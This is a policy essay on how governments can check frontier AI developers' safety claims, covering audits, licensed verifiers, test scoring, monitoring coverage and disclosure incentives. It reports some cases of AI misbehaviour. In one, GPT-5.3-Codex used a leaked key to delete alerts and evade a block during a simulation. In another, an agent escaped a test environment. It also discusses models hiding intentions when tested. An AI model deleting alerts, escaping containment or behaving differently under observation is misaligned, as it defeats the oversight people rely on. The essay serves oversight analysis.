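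Under Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could halt its internal use on its own. The government would also have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on the scale the state laws call catastrophic. That would be hard to show for a research model whose main danger was that it might corrupt a later one. ARI's approach would allow faster action, but a mistaken order could stop a company's research for three days before a court reviewed it.

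Confidentiality also limits who can check the filings. Investors and journalists can find mistakes in a public company's financial reports, but only officials would see most of ARI's filings. IFP wants companies to publish information about trends in automated research. Independent researchers could then question the figures, but publication could also encourage the race that Charnock and colleagues fear, if rivals saw one company moving much more of its computing power to internal research.

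The Trump administration may require less. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's Super Intelligence Force, has until about 1 February 2027 to recommend how the government should oversee AI. MeriTalk reports that his task force is considering mandatory incident reporting, but that he doesn't want to hold developers back. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, although divided government makes any new law uncertain. If companies had to report incidents, officials would learn when a company noticed that an internal model had caused trouble, but not how much of the company's research was already being done by AI with little human review.

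## What can a regulator check, and what must it take on trust?

Even if Congress adopted ARI's blueprint, officials would have to decide which of a developer's figures to believe. They can use electricity bills to help confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model, but no record can show what the company will decide next year. Most of what developers disclose falls into five kinds of claim.

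| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Who could obtain it | How an incomplete answer could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Records of chips, running time and electricity; training logs | Auditors inside the company; officials who can also question its cloud supplier | The total leaves out a later stage of training |
| Test results | Transcripts of every run; access to the model to repeat the test | Testers the developer invites; the EU AI Office; a court | The developer omits the number of attempts, or tests a different version of the model |
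| Strength of safeguards | Serious attempts to defeat them; logs of where they were running | Anyone can attack a public model, but the developer holds the logs | The safeguard works but covers only some of the traffic |
| Internal use | Access lists, records of code changes, monitoring logs, staff interviews | Auditors inside the company; officials with a subpoena; employees who speak up | The company describes its monitoring but not how much use it covers |
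| Future plans | Board papers, budgets, contracts, interviews | Employees; a court | The statement is true when the company makes it, and the plan then changes |

### Training compute

Training compute is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity the training used, and the number of seconds it ran. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, would perform about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. If the company then fine-tuned the model on the same chips for another 50 days, the total would reach 1.04 × 10²⁶ and the laws would apply.

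An inspector can compare each of these numbers with a separate record, and a cloud supplier or electricity company may hold some of those records. This probably makes compute the easiest of the five claims to check. Checking is harder when the developer owns its data centre, and harder still when the same chips served several projects. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could describe the last 50 days as an unrelated experiment, and the inspector would need the training logs to show that the company was still training the same model.

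### Test results

The scoring rule can affect a test result as much as the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed 12 of 15 simulated cyberattacks, where passing meant succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass a simulation 81% of the time. In another test, which measured consistency, OpenAI averaged the results of three attempts, and a model with the same 10% chance would score about 10%. Both rules are reasonable, since some attackers can try repeatedly while others have to avoid detection. OpenAI stated which rule it used in each test, so a reader can interpret the scores.

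A developer can also lower a score by counting refusals as wrong answers. On one biology test in the card, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts these responses as correct so that they don't make the model seem less capable than it is. A developer that counted them as wrong could report a score up to 30 points lower without falsifying anything.

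Transcripts can reveal dangers that a score leaves out. In one simulation, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system blocked it. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model could no longer finish, so OpenAI recorded the simulation as a failure. An official who saw only the word "fail" would not know that the model had found an attack its testers hadn't planned. OpenAI volunteered this information, but if a developer were less open, the official would need the transcripts to learn of it.

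Outside testers make the results more credible. Irregular and Apollo Research each examined a "near-final" version of GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. A regulator relying on such tests would want to know what changed afterwards. The developer could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the weights at each stage, which would show whether the weights had changed without revealing them.

### Strength of safeguards

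From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and help train them. About 50,000 people used these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which takes the figures from Anthropic's own report. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both logging and blocking. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors, and many of those vendors could not reliably screen out dangerous people.

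Someone who attacked the public version of a model during those eleven months could have found that its filters worked well without discovering the gap. An inspector therefore needs to ask how much traffic a filter covers as well as how often it works. If a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 5% of all dangerous requests take a route it doesn't cover, about 6% will get through instead of 1%. A determined attacker who discovered that route would use it for every request.

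Claims about secure test environments have the same weakness. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general said that before the Hugging Face attack, the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated. The agent escaped through a software vulnerability. A description of the environment could have been accurate in every other respect and still missed that flaw. Security specialists trying to break out would have provided better evidence, as would network records showing whether anything had already escaped.

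### Internal use and future plans

A company can truthfully tell officials that it monitors its models while examining only a small part of what they do. The testing organisation METR recommended in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. If a model misbehaved in five separate sessions, and each had a 10% chance of being monitored, the company would miss all five 59% of the time.

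An inspector can use access lists and records of code changes to see how widely staff use a model, and interviews to find out whether they follow the rules. The inspector should compare the records with the interviews, because employees may approve an AI system's changes without reading them. If an employee approved 2,000 lines of code three seconds after a model submitted them, that record would be better evidence of how the company reviews code than its written policy.

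Claims about future plans are the hardest to check. Suppose a developer tells officials in March that it has no plan to publish a model's weights, then decides in May to publish them. The March statement was true when the developer made it, and even complete access to its board papers that month would not have revealed the later decision. Officials would do better to ask for a commitment, such as 30 days' notice before publication, because they could prove it if the developer broke that commitment.

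Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggest a more general way to do this. In a safety case, the developer sets out step by step why it considers a system safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step, and states the conditions under which its reasoning holds. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts, and for extra training using about 10% of the original computing power. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer has to write a new case. An inspector couldn't verify the forecast of improvement but could check whether the developer had exceeded the allowances.

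The format also helps with the other claims, because the developer must explain why its evidence shows that the system is safe, and the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries think they do.

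### How much access does a tester need?

Most outside testing of frontier models began with black-box access, which lets a tester send questions to a model and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares it with deeper kinds of access.

| Kind of access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
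| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen questions | Find examples of failure |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Search for failures more efficiently |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Mount stronger attacks, uncover hidden abilities and study how the model reaches an answer |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Trace problems to their source and see what the developer already knew |

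Black-box testing can miss dangerous failures because nobody can try every question. If a model fails dangerously on one question in 1,000, an auditor who asks 1,000 random questions has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. The auditor would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of finding one, and a rarer failure would take many more.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to a question would affect the model's tendency to give a forbidden answer, then use the result to construct a question that works instead of searching at random. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from applying this method to models with public weights and then trying the same text on the closed models. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefit without white-box access, but only when an attack developed on an open model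 also works on the closed one.

An auditor who can retrain a model can also find out what it would do for someone who stole its weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but retraining on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training. Black-box tests may also fail to separate the model from the filters around it. If a closed model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the refusal could come from a filter that a thief would leave behind.

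Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more value on black-box access. They argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access because it protects trade secrets, costs less than the alternatives and works on different kinds of model. It also produces evidence that clearly comes from the system itself rather than from someone's description of it. But they agree that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

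The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur's case study is New York City's law on automated hiring tools. An auditor can learn a lot about such a tool by comparing how it treats many ordinary applicants. Regulators of frontier AI worry more about rare failures that a skilled attacker would look for, and the argument for deeper access is stronger for those failures.

Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical test, in which someone must decide what to presume before seeing the evidence. Suppose a regulator presumes that a model fails less than once in 1,000 questions unless an auditor proves otherwise. If the auditor finds no failures in 1,000 questions, the presumption stands and the model passes. If the regulator instead presumes that the model fails at least that often, the same result is not enough to clear it, because a model that failed once in 1,000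 questions would still answer 1,000 without a failure 37% of the time. The developer would have to pay for more testing. If a law doesn't state the presumption, it is unclear who benefits from weak evidence.

Developers worry that deeper access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tests on the developer's own servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Remote access is harder to design because some internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. A developer could cite that risk to refuse a useful test. Even with white-box access, researchers still can't read a large model's internal activity well enough to prove that it is safe.

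### What have outside reviewers been able to see?

METR's review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the most detailed public examples. The report argued that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as planting weaknesses in software or corrupting the training of later models. From 11 February 2026, METR had the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had separately tested the model's capabilities. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) went further in one respect by interviewing key employees.

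The questions uncovered facts that the report had left out. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic said that staff had checked those tasks for obvious problems, which reassured METR. Anthropic also admitted that one test of covert sabotage had methodological faults, which had probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. Even so, the faults led METR to conclude that other experiments in the report were more likely to contain errors nobody had caught.

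METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. To judge whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees, none of whom thought so in the end. The system card showed that three of them had at first thought it likely within three months with better tools, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. A regulator who saw only the final count of 0 of 16 would not know that any answers had changed.

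METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed with Anthropic mainly over whether the company's tests were sensitive enough to catch a model hiding bad intentions, since models may behave differently when they recognise a test. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. So even a reviewer with privileged access relied partly on evidence that became available only after release.

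METR's list of what it received includes neither the model's weights nor direct access to Anthropic's monitoring records. METR had to rely on Anthropic's answers for many facts about the company. It also reviewed an argument that Anthropic had written, which takes less work than building an independent case but makes it easier to miss a danger the developer left out. Their confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication. METR reports that the only redaction was a rewording of one minor point, and it wants future reviews to be done without a general veto.

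The review improved the report. Anthropic revised its text after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. In May, METR (2026) published a similar review of a section on the risks of automating research. But no law obliged Anthropic to invite either review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. It had not done so when Zvi (2026) commented on that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

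### When does a disclosure tell a regulator anything?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a firm may reveal bad news even when no law requires it. Their result assumes that the firm can stay silent but cannot lie, because others can check what it says.

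Suppose a model's score on a hacking test is equally likely to be 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%, and a lower score means a safer model. If no developer published its score, a regulator would assume the average, 30%. A developer whose model scored 10% or 20% would therefore publish. The regulator would then assume that any developer that stayed silent had scored 30%, 40% or 50%, an average of 40%, so a developer at 30% would publish too. A developer at 40% would follow for the same reason. Only a developer at 50% would have nothing to gain by publishing, so the regulator could infer that a silent developer had scored 50%.

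This reasoning fails if the regulator doesn't know whether the developer ran the test. Ronald Dye analysed that problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In the example, suppose half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove it. The regulator would now estimate a silent developer's score at about 34%, because many silent developers have no result to hide. Developers that scored 40% or 50% can therefore look safer than they are by staying silent. Requiring every developer to run a particular test would remove this excuse, even if developers didn't have to publish the results. None of the American state laws contains such a requirement.

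Protecting trade secrets is another innocent reason for developers to withhold information. A trusted reviewer can help by reading what the public cannot. METR examined Anthropic's five redactions and concluded that publishing those passages would have had some downside for the company and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought Anthropic could have released part of one. Readers could then be less suspicious of the redactions.

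The regulator must also be able to act on its suspicions. A customer who distrusts a silent company can buy elsewhere, but a California official who assumes the worst about a missing test result has no power to delay the model's release, so the developer loses little by saying nothing.

A claim conveys much less when nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much less. A regulator might want the strictness of its rules to match a model's risk, both on a scale from 0 to 100, while the developer always wants rules 10 points looser. If every level of risk is equally likely, the most the developer can credibly convey is whether the risk is above or below 70. The regulator can't believe a precise figure, because a developer whose model has a risk of 50 would gain by claiming 40. If the developer wanted rules at least 25 points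 looser, nothing it said would be credible.

Training compute and test results are closer to the verifiable claims that Grossman and Milgrom studied, provided the regulator can see the records. Future plans are closer to the unverifiable claims in Crawford and Sobel's model. Claims about safeguards and internal use could be closer to either, depending on how much access the regulator has. A right to inspect the logs can therefore make a company's statements more informative even if officials seldom use it, as long as the company expects them to notice a lie and respond.

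### Does it pay to tell the truth?

A developer that considers only its finances will tell the truth when

*a × d × F > G*

where *a* is the chance of an audit, *d* is the chance that the audit detects the false statement, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by concealment. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, a combined chance of 50% makes the expected penalty $500,000.

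Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That is about $178 million a day, so the expected penalty equals about four minutes of revenue. Total revenue overstates the gain from concealment, because a company would earn most of it without hiding anything. But if concealment let a developer of that size release a model one day earlier, and the model raised its revenue by 1%, the gain would be $1.78 million, more than three times the expected penalty.

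A combined chance of 50% is also too high for California, which has no routine audits. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* notes that the attorney general's office, which enforces the law, has hundreds of other priorities. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicts enforcement only in fairly egregious cases unless third parties check compliance. If the state investigated one false statement in 20 and proved half of those cases, the expected penalty would fall to $25,000.

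Better access raises the chance of detection, and raising that chance from 10% to 50% deters a company as much as a fivefold increase in the fine. But even if detection were certain, the expected penalty for one violation could not exceed $1 million. In the example of the early release, concealment would still be profitable with perfect inspection unless the court found at least two violations.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have capped fines for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and fines for later violations at 30%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, a first fine could have reached $50 million, which makes the expected fine $25 million at the same 50% chance. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of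 $65 billion, that would be $1.95 billion, or an expected fine of $975 million.

Fines are only part of what a company risks. Losing 1% of annual revenue because customers learned of a deception would cost that company $650 million. A judge might also order it to change its testing, as California wants in its case against OpenAI, and a delay of a few days could cost more than the fine. These losses belong in *F* too, and they probably deter large developers more than any state penalty does.

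Concern for reputation can also discourage honesty, because customers may react as badly to a truthful admission as to a discovered lie. A company deciding whether to report an embarrassing failure will count avoiding that harm as one benefit of staying quiet. Confidential reporting reduces the harm, but it also means customers may never learn of a false report and punish the company for it.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack even though California's disclosure rules didn't cover the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. So a developer may disclose bad news even when the law wouldn't fine it for staying silent. However, Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI may have expected investigators to identify its agents anyway.

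### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A regulator can have all the facts and still be unable to tell whether a developer broke its own rules. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 as its first model treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, basing its complaint on the company's own safety framework.

According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model reaches High cyber risk. They are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability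 to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability.

In its defence, OpenAI said its safety report had clarified ambiguous wording in the framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This objection is strong because a company that explains its rule in the same document that announces its decision can choose the reading that suits the decision.

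The two sides also disagree about the model's autonomy. OpenAI based its conclusion on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. In its system card, OpenAI described the cyberattack results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", though an improvement doesn't show that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

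OpenAI classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but it left out the extra safeguards because the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. In Cen and Alur's terms, OpenAI responded to uncertainty by presuming danger for cybersecurity but safety for autonomy. A regulator could decide whether that was consistent with the framework only if the framework specified which presumption applied.

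Officials investigating the complaint could ask for earlier drafts of the framework, the results of the autonomy tests and the minutes of the Safety Advisory Group. They could also ask for OpenAI's internal report on its cyber safeguards, which the system card only summarizes. These documents might show how OpenAI understood the framework's wording before it had a model to release, but they could not supply the definition of autonomy that the framework lacked. The public still doesn't know whether the state accepts OpenAI's reading.

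### What can the EU demand?

The European Commission has stronger tools for answering such questions. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 93 allows it to require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

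The fines described earlier also apply to a developer that deliberately or negligently refuses access or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Covering incomplete information matters because many of the gaps in the table at the start of this section involve statements that are true but leave something out. If the Commission asked for every run of a hacking test and received only those in which the model failed, it could fine the developer without proving that any of the scores were false.

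It is less clear how deep the Commission's access goes. Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. A developer could offer only an interface for querying the model and argue that nothing more is appropriate, which would leave the AI Office with the black-box access that Casper and colleagues consider insufficient. The Commission could reply that testing what thieves might do with a model requires retraining it, and that the developer can allow this on its own servers without handing over the weights.

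The Commission could not enforce these powers until August 2026, six months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. It doesn't have to announce a request for documents, so outsiders may not learn how often it makes one or whether the answers satisfy it. The usefulness of its requests will depend on the skill of the people who write them, because a developer can answer a badly chosen question truthfully and completely without revealing the danger.

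## Who has the expertise to do the checking?

Governments differ widely in how much expertise they can afford. The testing centre in the United States, home to most frontier developers, receives $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

The centre is part of the Commerce Department and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A new director lost the job within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope being closer to the president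 will bring the centre more money.

| Body | Money | People | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year | Acting director; recent departures | Voluntary, by agreement with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Voluntary, by agreement with developers |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million for outside technical help, tendered in 2025, besides its own budget | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models |
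| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 provides none for testing | SB 53 doesn't require any model testers | Receives reports but has no right to test |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Fees from large developers | New office; the law takes effect in January 2027 | Receives reports and can write rules requiring more |

Suppose a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads. (This and the other costs in this section are illustrative.) CAISSI could afford 25 specialists, or five for each of five developers. Each team of five would have to cover biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and the security of the weights. The British institute could afford about 200 specialists, but it has no legal right to test a model. The EU AI Office has that right, but only some of its staff can use it.

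### What can a government hire, and what can it not?

Governments can hire people who know how to break into a network, grow a virus or design a statistical test, though they usually pay less than AI companies. These people would still have to work out many of the methods themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight may miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

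Some information about weapons is classified, so a private tester without a security clearance may not be able to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one.

Other knowledge exists only inside the developer. Its staff know which experiments they abandoned, which warnings they dismissed and why they changed the training data. METR learned of the gap in Anthropic's scan of its training tasks by questioning the company. Someone with the same skills but no right to ask would not have found out. A government could hire a developer's former employees, but their knowledge of particular models soon goes out of date, and they may still own shares in the company or hope to return.

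A larger budget would therefore solve only part of the problem. Most proposals combine public money with private experts who have a right to inspect the company.

### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most detailed American plan for using private expertise. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private bodies as "independent verification organizations". A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks.

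The verifier would continuously assess the developer, including its internal use of models, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to change the text before officials saw it. The report would have to describe any material limits on the verifier's access. Officials could also demand the unredacted version, which Illinois's audit law doesn't allow them to do.

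If the verifier decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, even if the developer used it only internally. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

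To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan of its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of it adequate. Judging such a plan takes much of the expertise that the government is trying to get from verifiers, although the bill allows panels of experts to advise. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

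To be adequate, safeguards must reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A good tester can help estimate that risk, but how much of it the public should accept for benefits such as faster medical research is a political question. Under the bill, a private organisation would be the first to answer it.

Supporters expect competition to keep verifiers honest. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The government would set goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to meet them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, argues that rival verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. It also wants officials to have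 more ways to make a company fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

Competition will improve verification only if customers want careful verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation expects developers to avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive, but a careful verifier may well be slow and expensive. The bill's sections on licensing and verification contain no rule about who may dismiss a verifier, so a developer could presumably switch to a more lenient one when the verifier's contract ended. The market would also be very small, and a verifier with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left.

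A verifier's safety record would take too long to reveal careless work. Suppose careless verification leaves each developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and careful verification halves that chance. After ten years with two clients, a careless verifier would have an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophes among its clients, and a careful one about 90%. The government would have to examine the verifiers' work directly to tell them apart. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings.

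Lawsuits would do little to discipline verifiers either. The bill protects them from claims over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the victim would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since lawsuits over one disaster could bankrupt them. But a verifier that is unlikely to be held liable has less reason to be careful, so the threat of losing its licence matters more.

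Congress has not passed the bill. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her version would reportedly override only less stringent state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

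Verification would start slowly even if the bill passed. If it became law on 1 March 2027 and the Under Secretary licensed the first available verifier on 1 January 2028, the largest developers would have until 1 January 2029 to retain one.

### California's voluntary verifiers

Two related bills became law in California on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. A company may pay its verifier market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for removing a verifier over problems such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

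Developers don't have to use these verifiers. Their main reason to do so is that an audit that followed a recognised standard would count as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sued them over harm from their AI. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a dedicated state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. The agency must instead consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will bring knowledge the state lacks, but their employers have an interest in easy standards.

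The other law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could be lenient in the hope of being hired afterwards.

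Even supervising auditors costs money. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the register, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The top of that range equals CAISSI's entire budget.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 leaves more to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI agreed to adopt internal controls and have an outside auditor assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditor's reports, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The reported terms give officials no say in choosing the auditor and no right to see the findings.

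At a meeting on 3 December, the companies also agreed to form an internal team by 31 December 2026 and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards for the controls, so it could start work with no standards to audit against. If a company helped its auditor write the standards during that month, the auditor would later be checking its own work.

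The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. The accord suggests that its steps might later become law. If companies publish enough about their voluntary audits, a year of them could show legislators how long the work takes and what access auditors need. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but there too the developer will choose and pay the auditor.

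### Evaluators and supervisors inside the company

An outside evaluator embedded at a developer can learn some of what its staff know by working there every day. The evaluator might hear engineers argue about a strange result before anyone has decided whether to report it, while a visiting auditor mostly sees what the company has prepared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. But the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Evaluators may therefore hesitate to publish a finding that could lead a company to end the arrangement.

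Government supervisors don't need a company's permission to investigate it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) proposes adapting bank supervision to AI developers. Bank supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and decide for themselves what to investigate. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach et al., 2015) describes how the US Federal Reserve assigned a team to each of the largest banks, with about 15 to 20 people per team in 2014. Supervisors don't always need to work at the company. American nuclear inspectors have offices at power plants because the danger is physical, but British bank supervisors mostly work from their own buildings.

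Teams of that size for five AI developers would total 75 to 100 people. At $400,000 each, they would cost $30 million to $40 million a year, three to four times CAISI's budget. A levy could cover the cost, as fees often do in banking. $40 million is about 0.06% of the annualised revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic alone.

Close contact risks regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. They may hope for a much better-paid job at the company or gradually adopt its view of which risks matter. Wills suggests moving supervisors to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for one they supervised. He also wants them to examine the same question at several companies at once. A supervisor who has seen how three developers monitor their agents will more easily notice that a fourth does it badly.

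| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from those that Commerce has licensed | The developer | No rule on dismissal by the developer; Commerce can revoke the licence |
| Verifier under California's SB 813 | A company that wants one, from those the state has designated | Usually the company | The company, under its contract; the state can end the designation |
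| Auditor under the White House Accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Evaluator embedded voluntarily | The developer | Depends on the agreement | The developer |
| Government supervisor | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The government |

### What happens when the company picks its own auditor?

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this question, run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Certain factories there had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

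The experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less. The largest reductions were among those that had polluted most, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

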